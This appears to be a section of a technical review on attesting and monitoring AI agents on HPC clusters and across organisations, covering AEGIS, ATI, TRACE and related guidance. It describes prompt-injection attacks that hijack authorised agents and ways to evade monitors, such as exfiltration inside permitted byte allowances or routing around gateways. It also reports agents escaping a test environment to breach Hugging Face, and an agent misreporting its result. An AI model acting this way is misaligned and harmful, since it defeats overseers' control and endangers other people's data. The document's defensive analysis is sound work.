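*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a cluster into four zones. NIST, the US standards institute, published it as a conceptual guide, not a list of requirements. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) have since adapted 60 of NIST's general security controls to these clusters.

| Zone | What it contains | What a user's agent can do there |
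|---|---|---|
| Access | Login machines, web portals and data transfer; the only zone with a direct link to outside networks | Log in with the user's account and prepare a job |
| Management | The scheduler, which decides when and where jobs run, plus system settings and logs | Send commands to the scheduler, but not log in |
| Computing | The machines that run the jobs | Run programs, often beside other people's jobs |
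| Storage | Shared file systems | Read and change any file that the user's permissions allow |

These zones keep ordinary users away from the administrators' machines but do less to separate users from each other. According to Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, file permissions and the operating system are often the only boundary between users. There may be no boundary between two projects that belong to the same user.

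An agent normally works under its user's account, so it can access whatever the user can. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who belongs to projects A and B and asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. The job's log contains an instruction that an attacker planted, and the agent follows it into project B's files. The login is valid, the permissions allow the access, and the scheduler charges the work to the right account. None of these controls has a record of what the researcher asked for. Blocking the agent from reading the log would not help, because the agent needs it to diagnose the failure.

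Li calls this a "hijacked authorized agent". The argument comes from a position paper by AEGIS's lead author, which reports no experiments.

Some computing centres govern agents through rules for users. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* page allows an agent to run commands that the user has reviewed and approved, but prohibits it from submitting or operating jobs independently. The university's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* also bans agents that pursue a goal without approval for each action. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* lets agents submit jobs but holds users responsible for everything their agents do. LUMI's *AI agent guide*, for a European supercomputer, also holds users responsible and warns that stricter rules may follow. None of these rules requires attestation from an agent. Arizona requires human approval instead,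 which would rule out most of the unattended work that AEGIS is supposed to make safe.

### Turning a job into limits

AEGIS gives each agent a profile of permitted behaviour, based on its job. The profile can limit:

- the files the agent may read or change, and how much data it may use;
- the servers it may contact, and how much it may send them;
- the tools it may run;
- its running time, its memory and the machines it may use;
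- the projects and other agents with which it may share data.

A hypothetical profile for the failed job in project A might let the agent read that project's folder, run a few diagnostic tools and send up to 5 megabytes to the company that hosts its language model. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model infer the limits from the job description. Li and colleagues advise human review where security matters most. AEGIS then signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, so an attacker cannot substitute a looser profile.

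On each machine, AEGIS loads a small monitoring program into the operating system's kernel through a Linux feature called eBPF. The program watches six system calls, the requests that software makes to the kernel: opening, reading and writing files, connecting to a server, sending data and starting a program. Every second by default, a collector on the machine signs a bundle containing the agent's file accesses, its data totals and a hash of its process state.

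In RFC 9334's terms, the collector belongs to the attesting environment and the agent is the target, so the agent does not vouch for its own conduct. A central verifier compares each bundle with the profile and sends random challenges so that a machine cannot delay its reports. But Li and colleagues assume that the kernel and collector have not been compromised, and they do not describe a TEE for the signing key, so a cautious site would still want platform checks like those in MITRE's framework.

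Other researchers record agents' conduct differently. *VIGIL* (2026) takes its rules from the documentation of an agent's tools and checks the sequence of tool calls, so it can enforce their order, for example by requiring a check before the agent releases a file. In *Proof of Execution* (2026), Rhodes and Kang of the company AlphaBitCore propose a certificate that a system issues only if the recorded run satisfied its contract. An agent could perhaps show this certificate at its next gateway, whereas AEGIS sends its evidence to the cluster's own verifier.

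### What Slurm does with a verdict

| Verdict | Response |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Minor violation | Limit the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate violation | Withdraw its access to shared storage |
| Severe violation | Suspend the job |
| Critical violation | End the job and revoke its credentials |

Li and colleagues do not specify which violations belong in which class. The choice matters because an agent with less processor time can still send out a small file. Withdrawing storage permissions after a moderate violation could also stop the researcher's other work, because those permissions usually apply to users and groups, not individual jobs.

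All these responses come after Slurm has accepted the job. To require behavioural attestation, an owner would also need a rule that refuses any agent without a profile and a way to find agents that users start without declaring them, neither of which the paper describes.

The verifier also keeps a shared record of the file and network activity of all agents on the cluster. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it within a set time, the verifier raises an alert. This is meant to catch relays, in which an agent with access to sensitive data leaves a copy in a shared folder and a second agent sends it out, because each agent may look harmless on its own.

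Ordinary scientific pipelines also pass files from one program to the next, so the profiles have to list every authorised exchange. A longer time window catches slower relays but also flags more legitimate exchanges.

### One job, two checks

Suppose the researcher's agent runs in an approved container, and the site checks its software hashes and its conduct. The conduct check uses the invented profile above, which also lets the agent edit project A's settings to repair the job.

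| What the agent does | Software check | Conduct check |
|---|---|---|
| Starts, and reads the failed job's log | Pass | Compliant |
| Opens a file in project B | Pass | Violation: file outside the profile |
| Contacts a server that is not on its list | Pass | Violation: forbidden server |
| Sends 4 megabytes of project A's data to its model's host | Pass | Compliant: permitted server, within the limit |
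| Changes a number in project A's settings and reruns the simulation | Pass | Compliant: permitted file and tool |

The software check returns the same result throughout because nobody altered the software, though a runtime layer like the one MITRE proposes might detect the forbidden server. The conduct check catches the second and third actions, which is an advantage over hashes. But it allows the last two, even if the planted instruction caused them. Li and colleagues criticise existing defences for checking identity and not intent, but AEGIS does not check intent either. It checks whether an action falls within a list, which can only approximate what the researcher wanted.

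### The experiments

The team tested four kinds of attack. In the first two, the agent reads a planted instruction, either in a shared project file or in a temporary folder that several users' jobs share on one machine. The third uses a compromised tool, and the fourth is a relay between agents.

| | Prototype on one 256-core machine | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | All four kinds, in three runs each | 4 of 4, or 3 of 4 without an optional layer |
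| False alarms | Not tested | 0 in six workflows with 42 actions |
| Time to detection | About 0.5 seconds | Not comparable, since it analyses recorded traces |
| Cost | About 0.04% of processor time for the verifier | 1.1% overhead with 10 agents, 4.0% with 500 |
| Time for Slurm to respond | Not reported | Not reported |

The detection time follows from the test's design, because the team started each attack halfway through a one-second interval and the next bundle arrived half a second later. An attack that started just after a bundle arrived would go unnoticed for nearly a second. With bundles every 10 seconds, the median delay was 5 seconds.

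AEGIS detects a forbidden action after it has happened and then tries to stop the next one. The test attacks sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, roughly a few lines of text, before they were detected. A real attacker could send data much faster. At 100 megabytes a second, an agent could send 50 megabytes in half a second, and more while Slurm carried out the response. Li and colleagues acknowledge this delay.

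AEGIS detected the relay on a single machine, but Li and colleagues have not shown on real hardware that it can correlate agents on different machines. They say that their central verifier is not yet the right design for clusters with thousands of machines.

In the simulation, AEGIS beat four simpler defences. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, and an analysis of each agent's behaviour in isolation caught none. The team built these four defences itself and ran them on its own attack traces.

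The perfect score in the simulation depended on an optional layer that looks for known patterns of malicious instructions. AEGIS leaves this layer off by default, and without it the detection rate fell to 75%. The attack it then missed used a compromised tool. This was apparently a version built to get past the other checks, because the tool attack in the main simulation had triggered seven findings. Removing any one of three other checks also let one attack through, and a profile that listed only file paths caught nothing. The test shows that each check works against its matching attack, but it gives little indication of how AEGIS would do against an attack the team had not thought of.

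The 0.04% figure covers only the verifier, so the total overhead is harder to judge. In a stress test of the monitoring program, opening files took 24% longer and reading them 28.3% longer. Li and colleagues rightly call these upper bounds, because a real job does more than open and read files. Their simulation puts the overhead at 0.33% for jobs that mostly calculate and 3.87% for jobs that mostly move data. They also report that 14 of 16 simulated set-ups stayed below 5%, but do not identify the other two in the text. None of these figures measures how much an actual scientific program slows down on the actual machine. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues advise sites to measure this, because scientists may value security only as long as it does not noticeably slow their research.

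### False alarms

The false-alarm test covered genomics, machine-learning training, climate data, simulation steering, a report that nearly used up its data allowance and a pair of cooperating agents. None of the 42 actions set off an alert. Even if these actions were a fair sample of normal work, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% per action, at 95% confidence. They were probably less likely to set off alerts than normal work, since the team chose both the workflows and the limits.

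Mistakes matter more in monitoring than in admission because there are many more chances to make one. The military-coalition prototype judged each request once, and a drone that it wrongly refused could ask again. AEGIS judges an eight-hour job 28,800 times. If one check in 100,000 went wrong independently of the others (a hypothetical rate), the chance of at least one false alarm during the job would be

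1 − (1 − 0.00001)²⁸⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 25%.

False alarms would cluster in jobs with incomplete profiles. A job whose profile omits a folder it needs would trigger one every time it opened that folder, while a job with a complete profile might never trigger one. If AEGIS classes a false alarm as critical and ends the job, the simulation loses all work since its last saved state.

If attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 agent jobs, of which attackers hijack 10. Suppose also that AEGIS catches all 10 but flags 1% of the legitimate jobs, or about 100. Only 10 of the roughly 110 alarms, about 9%, would be real. Staff who spend their days clearing false alarms may loosen the profiles and miss more attacks. A period like the learn mode in MITRE's framework would show a site which rules legitimate jobs break.

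### Gaps in the profile and the sensors

Li and colleagues say their main limitation is that a profile may permit too much, in which case actions it should have forbidden do not count as violations. They also call their limits resistant to evasion, because disguising a forbidden action does not make it permitted. That is true of any action the sensors record, but an attacker can also direct the agent towards actions that the profile permits.

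Patient data could leave the cluster through a permitted connection without AEGIS detecting it. An agent has to send data to its language model, and the traffic is encrypted, so AEGIS can count the bytes but not read them. Under a hypothetical allowance of 5 megabytes, an agent could send out 10,000 patient records of 500 bytes each without a violation. A lower limit would reduce the loss but might also stop the agent from doing its job.

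Good profiles are especially hard to write for research. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues note that an experiment's results can create a need for more data. An agent investigating a failure may have to look in an unexpected folder, and a strict profile would treat this as misconduct. Li leaves open how users should define a task when they cannot predict its course.

The sensors also have gaps. They monitor six system calls that cover the usual ways of using files and networks, but some clusters let machines exchange data directly between their memories. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues warn that this traffic may bypass the kernel, where AEGIS does its monitoring. An attacker with full control of a machine could also tamper with the collector. On some clusters, full control of one computing machine can give the attacker full control of all the others.

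### A check before the job starts

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's jobs before they reach the scheduler. The system's launch gate compares the agent's command with the site's list of permitted programs and its limits on job size and running time. It rejects any command that it cannot fully interpret. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the system, and tested it on one computer.

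Once a job is running, a supervisor watches each of its parallel processes. It pauses a process when its short-lived permission expires, and ends a process if the hardware device that holds the machine's signing key reports tampering. Unlike AEGIS, the supervisor does not check which files the job opens.

In the main test, 16 agents using a small language model attempted 108 legitimate launches and 24 that planted instructions had told them to make. The gate allowed all 108 legitimate launches and refused the other 24. Supervision added about 3 seconds to a job's start-up, which is negligible for a job that runs for an hour. The test used signing keys stored in software because the hardware device was not yet attached.

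Metere's system is easier to install because it runs under the user's own account. AEGIS needs its eBPF program in the kernel of every machine, and Metere argues that administrators dislike such additions because they must review them, install them everywhere and maintain them through every upgrade. But because the job and the agent use the same account, the agent can change files that a running job reads and, on some machines, the job's memory.

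The tests also accidentally produced a permitted job that computed the wrong thing and an agent that misreported a correct result. AEGIS would have trouble with both, since neither requires a forbidden file, server or tool. Metere advises sites to set the inputs themselves, run important jobs under an account the agent cannot use, recompute results from the program's own output and independently verify every number that feeds into a decision.

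## Agents that cross organisations: ATI and TRACE

AEGIS and Metere's launch gate each work inside one cluster, whose owner controls the machines and the rules. But an agent can call agents that belong to other organisations. Suppose the hospital admits the accounting firm's agent to its billing network, where the agent finds an invoice that an insurer should pay. It sends the details to the insurer's claims agent and acts on the answer. The claims agent now holds hospital data, although the hospital's gateway never checked it. Its answer could also contain a planted instruction, which would enter the billing network through an agent the hospital has approved.

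Two designs from 2026 address parts of this problem. Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), a university prototype tested only in simulation, puts a checkpoint in front of each organisation's agents. TRACE is a draft specification for signed records of what an agent ran and which tools it called, and early software exists to produce these records.

### How ATI checks a request

Nguyen and Husain (2026) note in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* that the common toolkits for building agents give the agents no identity that another organisation can verify. Their design has five groups of checks, which they call planes.

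| Plane | What it does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checks that the agent signed the request with its own key | On entry |
| Trust | Checks that a partner organisation issued the agent's certificate, and that it is still valid | On entry |
| Attestation | Compares the model, tools and system prompt with approved versions | Just before the model runs |
| Policy | Applies fixed rules to what the agent reads and writes | At every database call |
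| Accountability | Signs each allowed action into a log, but blocks nothing | At every database call |

All five run as ordinary code outside the language model, so no prompt can talk them into an exception.

Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners, so ATI, unlike AGTP and ANS, needs no central registry. An organisation may certify only its own agents, so someone who stole the insurer's signing key could create fake insurer agents but not fake hospital agents.

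Before calling the model, the checkpoint runs the attestation check. It compares the running model, the pinned tools' code and a hash of the system prompt with the approved values recorded when the organisation set up the agent. If anything differs, the checkpoint refuses the request.

These comparisons vary in strength. Changing one character of the prompt changes its hash, but the prototype identifies a tool only by the names of its module and function. An attacker who rewrote the function and kept both names would apparently pass. The model comparison is also limited when the model runs elsewhere. The weights of GPT-4o-mini, one of the test models, are on OpenAI's servers, so the checkpoint can compare only the model's name.

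### Fourteen attacks in a simulated federation

Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations, each with five agents modelled on university offices such as admissions and financial aid. The attack trials involved two of these organisations. They ran each of 14 attacks in five wordings on five language models, three times each, for a total of 75 trials per attack. The models were small or old by 2026 standards. A panel of five models then voted on whether each attack had been stopped. Four of the five judges were also being tested, so models sometimes judged their own responses.

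| Attack | Plane aimed at it | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with all four blocking planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | Identity | 20% | 100% |
| Stolen or forged certificate | Trust | 53% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | Trust | 37% | 100% |
| Expired certificate | Trust | 54% | 100% |
| Certificate from the wrong organisation | Trust | 75% | 100% |
| Swapped model | Attestation | 0% | 100% |
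| Poisoned tool | Attestation | 79% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | Attestation | 27% | 100% |
| Transaction submitted twice | Policy | 15% | 75% |
| Change ordered by another organisation | Policy | 15% | 71% |
| Bulk export by an insider | Policy, in part | 96% | 81% |
| Agent told to abandon its role | None | 44% | 67% |
| Instruction hidden in data | None | 51% | 52% |
| Private data combined from two offices | Accountability, which only flags it | 31% | 32% |

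The average rose from 43% to 84%, but the team did not run every attack at every step. For the expired certificate, the wrong issuer and the altered prompt, it ran only the baseline and the step with the deciding plane, and inferred the other values. For the 11 attacks that it ran at every step, the average rose from 40% to 80%. Attestation raised that average from 57% to 69%, almost entirely through gains on the swapped model and the poisoned tool.

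The swapped model is the best argument for attestation. With no defence, an attack failed only if the language model happened to refuse. The substitute model did the task as asked, so nothing in the conversation revealed the swap. Comparing the running model with the approved one caught the swap every time. But the perfect scores for attestation are close to guaranteed, because each attack changed the value that the plane compares. They confirm that the code works, though an attacker who knew about the check might choose a change that it does not cover.

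Smaller differences in the table mean little. Rates for attacks that no plane targets moved by 10 to 25 points between steps, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. The apparent drop for bulk exports is within that range. Some early trials may also have been scored on empty replies because calls to the models had failed.

A rule in the policy plane blocks any write to an organisation's records if the request started outside that organisation. In one run, the first organisation told the second to mark a student as graduated. The second organisation's agent saved the change when ATI was absent, but with ATI the rule blocked the write even though the request had passed the entry checks. The rule acts only when an agent makes the database call it covers, which is why the rate stopped at 71%.

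ATI does not target instructions hidden in data. Its results against these attacks depended on the model, with one model stopping 93% of them and two stopping none. The hospital would therefore still be exposed to an instruction planted in the insurer's answer.

ATI's checks had little effect on task success or speed. Normal tasks succeeded in 91% of 90 trials without ATI and 92% with it. A full set of checks took about 174 microseconds, while a call to a language model usually takes seconds.

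### The second agent in ATI

The simulation does not test the hospital's problem, because ATI checked the attacked agent's software only where a request first entered the federation. When one organisation's agent passed the request to another organisation, ATI checked at entry only whether that partner had been revoked. It still applied the policy rules to every database call, but it did not compare the second agent's model, tools or prompt with approved values.

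All eight organisations also ran in one process on one computer, which held both the approved values and the agents under test. The attestation plane measured no program binaries, containers or host machines and produced no signed reports, so by the definition used for the other systems here, it was a configuration check and not yet attestation.

Nguyen and Husain have released a separate software package that comes closer. It lets the caller's organisation write the approved model, tools and prompt hash into the agent's identity token. Each request must then include a report, signed by the caller's host, of what the agent is running now. The insurer could use this to check the accounting firm's agent. But the published results come from the simulation, not the package.

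The package also relies heavily on the caller. A compromised host can sign a false report. A TEE would address this weakness, but ATI does not use one yet. The approved values come from the caller's own organisation, so the insurer learns only that the firm is running what the firm approved. The receiver demands a report only if the token contains those values, so a firm can avoid attestation by leaving them out. A zone that requires attestation therefore needs its own rule to refuse tokens without them.

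### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE stands for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, introduced it in June 2026 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in August. The Linux Foundation (2026) names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as co-developers. The project's summary, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), describes it as a developer preview that may change before version 1.0.

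A record is a single signed file that combines existing standards.

| Part | What it states | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Format and time of issue | Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711), which builds on the RFC 9334 architecture |
| Subject | Which workload ran | SPIFFE |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, formats for listing components |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement | Entity Attestation Token |
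| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the system enforced them | None listed |
| Data class | How sensitive the data were | None listed |
| Tool transcript | Number of tool calls and a hash of their log | MCP and A2A, protocols for calling tools and other agents |
| Build | Who built the software, and how | SLSA |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict | EAR, a format for attestation results |
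| Log entry | Where to find the record in a public log | SCITT |

The recipient can check the file without contacting whoever issued it. However, a valid signature does not mean that the TEE measured every value in the file. The project's sample record names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights. The operator's TEE cannot reach those weights, so the hash would have to come from the company that serves the model. The sample's time of issue also works out to 23 June 2025, a year before the log entry it points to, which is an error that a freshness check would catch.

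Records come from a gateway called cMCP, which sits between an agent and its tools. It handles calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026) describes the steps:

1. At start-up, the gateway puts a hash of its policy into the TEE's signed report.
2. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which allows it, denies it or removes part of its content.
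3. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a log in which every entry depends on the one before.
4. At the end of the session, it signs a TRACE record that covers the log.

Operators can instead ask for a record after every call. These records matter more since MCP's release of 28 July 2026, which lets an agent's successive calls go to different servers, so there may be no single server that handles the whole exchange.

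By default, the gateway accepts hardware evidence up to 24 hours old, compared with a 60-second interval in MITRE's framework. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), the gateway also runs on ordinary computers in a development mode, which produces signed records with no proof from a chip. A zone that requires attestation has to distinguish these records from those with hardware evidence.

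Imran Siddique, who leads TRACE at OPAQUE, acknowledges further limits in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026). A record proves which policy ran, but not that it was the right one. It covers the gateway but not the tool server, and it does not protect against someone with physical access to the machine. Siddique reports successful checks of real hardware evidence from AMD and Intel machines in two commercial clouds. Publishing each record in a public log was still unfinished in July, and until that works, an operator can withhold an embarrassing record.

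### Adoption and control of TRACE

The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE in ten weeks. OPAQUE (2026) reports just over 135,000 and specifies that these are downloads of the reference library. Downloads include automated installations and repeat downloads by the same developer, so they are a poor guide to the number of users. Neither announcement names an organisation that relies on TRACE records in production.

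Both announcements initially named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work. The Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) corrected its article after learning of the change.

OPAQUE also has a commercial interest in how zones use the records. Siddique proposes that anyone may produce evidence for free, while a commercial authority vouches for it, much as certificate authorities do for websites. Siddique acknowledges that such an authority would concentrate power, and that a format tends to change to suit its largest implementer. OPAQUE currently holds that position, so the Linux Foundation's neutral governance will matter only if other companies build on TRACE too.

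### Records and barriers

A record tells someone what happened, while a barrier stops it from happening. The cMCP gateway can do either, depending on its mode.

| Mode | If the policy forbids a call | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing (default) | The gateway blocks it | Production |
| Advisory | The gateway logs it and lets it through | First deployment |
| Silent | The gateway lets it through without logging it | Measuring normal use |

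In advisory mode, an agent could send patient data to a forbidden server and still receive a valid TRACE record of having done so. A hospital that asks only for a valid TRACE record would accept this one. The hospital should also require the record to show enforcing mode and the hash of a policy the hospital has approved.

OPAQUE supports its case for TRACE by citing OpenAI's disclosure of a break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised infrastructure at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

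OPAQUE rightly argues that written policies and sandbox settings "do not, by themselves, prove which controls remained in force". Signed records might also have helped with attribution. If all the agents' calls had gone through a gateway like cMCP, OpenAI could have searched the logs for connections to Hugging Face and identified the agents that made them.

But by OPAQUE's own account, the models found an unexpected path out of their environment. A gateway logs only the calls that reach it, so if the agents had gone around it, their records would still have been valid, with an accurate count of the permitted calls and no trace of the attack. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced some safeguards for the test. A record would have confirmed that this weaker, approved policy was in force, but the problem was not that the agents were running under the wrong policy.

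A record would not have stopped the attack either, because by default it appears only when the session ends. Blocking the attack would have required a policy that forbade the connections and a network that left no way around the gateway. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by demanding records, because an intruder who enters through a security flaw doesn't present any.

### A chain of three agents

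In the billing example, suppose the insurer's claims agent cannot read the scanned invoice and passes it to a third agent, run by a document-processing contractor. Suppose also that every organisation uses the ATI package with reports from a TEE and that every agent produces TRACE records, which is more than anyone has built so far.

| Step | What the receiver can verify | Where proof is lost |
|---|---|---|
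| Firm's agent enters the hospital's billing network | The firm's certificate and the agent's software | The hospital learns nothing about agents further along |
| Firm's agent sends the invoice to the insurer's agent | The same facts about the firm's agent | The insurer cannot see what the hospital allowed the firm to share |
| Insurer's agent sends it to the contractor's agent | The insurer's certificate and its agent's software | The contractor cannot see that the task came from the firm, or the data from the hospital |
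| The answer travels back to the firm's agent | Nothing, because ATI checks requests and not answers | The firm cannot tell which agent read the invoice, or with what software |

The hospital's permission is the first thing to be lost. If the hospital had let the firm's agent share invoice totals but not patients' names, the agent could still send the whole invoice, and every certificate along the chain would be valid. Otsuka and colleagues state that each handover in a chain should be able to narrow the permitted actions but never widen them. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for delegated access, handles one handover well but has no way to link several. Nguyen and Husain left out delegation tokens, which would carry such limits from agent to agent, because every call in their simulation passed through a single checkpoint, which three separate companies would not have.

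An investigator cannot reconstruct the link from the records. The sample TRACE record has no field for the agent that delegated the task or for an earlier record in the chain, and ATI's log also omits who delegated to whom. An investigator might try to match the hashes of what each agent sent and received, but agents tend to rephrase requests as they pass them on. In the ATI run about the graduated student, the first agent received an instruction to contact the other organisation and sent a differently worded request, so the hashes would not match.

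Timing is little better for finding the call about the hospital's invoice. If the insurer's agent made 40 calls to the contractor in one session, its record would contain the number of calls and one hash of the whole log. The investigator would need the insurer to open the log itself. Newer records list the tool and the decision for each call, but 40 calls to the same contractor would still look alike.

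Two individual internet drafts address this gap, though neither has the IETF's endorsement. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each party keep audit records linking the user's intent, the delegation, the authorisation and the action. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. With the messages themselves, an investigator could follow a rephrased request from one company to the next. But the records would contain patient data, and each company would have to protect its copy.

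The hospital can address the first handover sooner. It could admit the firm's agent only with a recent hardware-backed record showing that the agent's gateway is in enforcing mode, under a policy that limits its calls to named partners. If the firm's network also prevents the agent from bypassing that gateway, the agent can send the invoice only to the insurer. The insurer's call to the contractor would still be outside the hospital's control, so the hospital would have to forbid it by contract or get the insurer to apply the same rule.

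## How firms and official guidance set the level

The hospital has no say in how the insurer builds or approves its claims agent, but a firm that builds its own agents can set rules for them from the start. The GitHub user judeper publishes FSI-AgentGov, a framework of such rules for financial firms whose staff build agents with Microsoft's workplace tools. It binds only the firms that adopt it, since it is not a regulator's rule. *Zones and Tiers*, the part that grades agents (version 1.6.2, May 2026), names no firm that has adopted the framework and reports no tests.

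### Personal, team and enterprise agents

The framework places every agent in one of three zones. These zones classify agents by risk and do not describe places, so they resemble what other designs call trust tiers. (FSI-AgentGov uses "tier" for something separate: whether an agent runs in a development, test or production environment.)

| | Personal | Team | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | The user's own Microsoft 365 data | Internal department data | Customer data and other regulated data |
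| Approval | Self-service | Manager or department head | Governance committee and legal department |
| Log retention | 30 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| Managed environment | Not required | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Human oversight | Optional | Recommended | Mandatory |
| Set-up time | 1–2 days | 1–2 weeks | 3–6 weeks |

A managed environment is a workspace in Microsoft's Power Platform where administrators can enforce rules, such as a limit on how widely users may share an agent. The requirement to use one rises from "not required" to "mandatory", much as attestation does in other designs, but the firm, rather than the agent, must meet it.

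The framework is weaker because it sets no requirement for personal agents. Sharing limits are supposed to stop an employee from sharing a personal agent with a whole department before anyone has approved it. But the framework enforces those limits through managed environments and groups of environments, so they are not automatically enforced if a firm leaves personal agents outside both.

The firm assigns an agent to a zone by giving it 0, 1 or 2 points for each of six factors, including the sensitivity of its data and the number of its users. A total of up to 2 means Personal, 3 to 6 means Team, and 7 or more means Enterprise. Some facts override the total. For example, a financial adviser's agent that looks up clients' phone numbers might get 2 points for customer data, 2 for using the customer database and 1 for falling under a supervision rule. Its total of 5 would put it in Team, but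 any agent that reads customers' personal data belongs in Enterprise regardless of its total. Without that override, an agent with very sensitive data could stay in a lower zone just because few people used it.

### Where attestation would fit

Most of these controls are administrative and rely on people to approve agents, review them and keep records. The technical controls mainly restrict users and data connections. The "attestation" that the framework requires at the monthly review of enterprise agents is a reviewer's sign-off, not signed evidence from a machine.

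None of this proves that the agent in production is the one the committee approved. The framework's release process for enterprise agents comes closest, with tests at an earlier stage, a 48-hour review of changes and automated rollback. An administrator could still bypass it and edit the agent's prompt or add a tool.

Cryptographic attestation could detect such a change. The firm would store hashes of the approved program, prompt and tool list, and a gateway would check the agent against them whenever the agent requested regulated data. The firm could skip this check for personal agents, recommend it for team agents and require it for enterprise agents, perhaps at the Full depth of MITRE's framework for agents that can move money. The firm would need Microsoft's help, because the agents run on Microsoft's cloud and only Microsoft could supply evidence about the host.

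### Advice from six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the joint work of six national agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA, one of the two American agencies, announced its release on 1 May 2026. It is advice for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry, and creates no legal duty.

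Most of its recommendations on admission concern identity. Each agent should have its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents running, and refuse any agent or key not in it. Agents should also give fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call.

Even the fresh proof shows only which agent is calling, not what software it is running. A further recommendation is that organisations should require cryptographic attestation "where agents must prove that they are running expected and unmodified code".

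The word "where" leaves the scope unclear. It could mean that every agent must give this proof, or that only some situations require attestation. The agencies also don't specify how often to check, who should supply the reference values or whether hardware must sign the evidence. They don't set different requirements for different zones either, so an owner who follows the advice still has to choose the level.

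They do recommend starting with little access and autonomy, adding more in phases and withdrawing it after failures. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, whereas FSI-AgentGov's examples of enterprise agents include trading, credit scoring and client service. A firm that followed both documents would admit almost no agents to its Enterprise zone for now, even after building an elaborate approval process for it.

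### NIST's open questions

NIST has not yet made recommendations. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published on 5 February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. They ask the public whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce that. They mention attestation by name only when describing SPIRE, one of several standards and tools the project might use.

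The project would start with agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. It might therefore help the hospital manage its own agents, but it would not cover what the hospital should require of an outside agent at the gateway.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on them for *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post that focuses on basic failures: people lend agents their own passwords, give them keys that never expire and grant them more access than they need. The post mentions hardware roots of trust only as something cloud deployments may be able to use.

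The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project as "Soliciting Comments" ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI"). NCCoE has released a summary of the comments but not yet a draft project description. NIST also consulted separately on agent security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

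| Document | Force | Identity | Attestation of software or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSI-AgentGov | Binds only firms that adopt it | Controls on users' logins and sharing | None |
| Six-agency guidance | Advice | Own keys for each agent, and a registry | Recommended, with unclear scope |
| NIST concept paper | Questions for a possible project | Several candidate standards | An open question |

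The binding rules for financial firms cover matters other than attestation. FSI-AgentGov cites American rules on supervision and record-keeping but presents none of them as a reason for cryptographic attestation. A firm that requires attestation today is therefore mostly following its own judgement of the risk.

### Why one roadmap leaves hardware until later

*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) proposes the Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy (MIGT), a framework for managing the identities of AI systems and other software in large organisations. Nobody has yet tested its four-phase roadmap in a long-term study.

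In the first phase, which lasts six months, an organisation lists its AI identities, assigns each a human owner and replaces its most dangerous credentials. The target is an owner for more than 90% of active AI identities. In the second phase, from month 6 to month 12, it introduces short-lived workload identities, starting with the highest-risk agents, and records normal behaviour. Hardware attestation comes in the third phase, from month 12 to month 24, and in the fourth.

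Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that attestation "provides no governance value" for an agent with no registration, owner or cryptographic credential. If such an agent sends a gateway a valid hardware report, the gateway has no registry entry and therefore no approved version to compare with the report. Without a credential tied to the report, the gateway also cannot verify that the agent's requests come from the machine that produced the report. No owner is responsible for fixing any problems.

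Excessive access is another reason to start with the basics. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite a figure that 1 in 20 machine identities on Amazon's cloud has full administrator rights. Attestation would not limit the damage that an agent with those rights could cause.

### The case for attesting early

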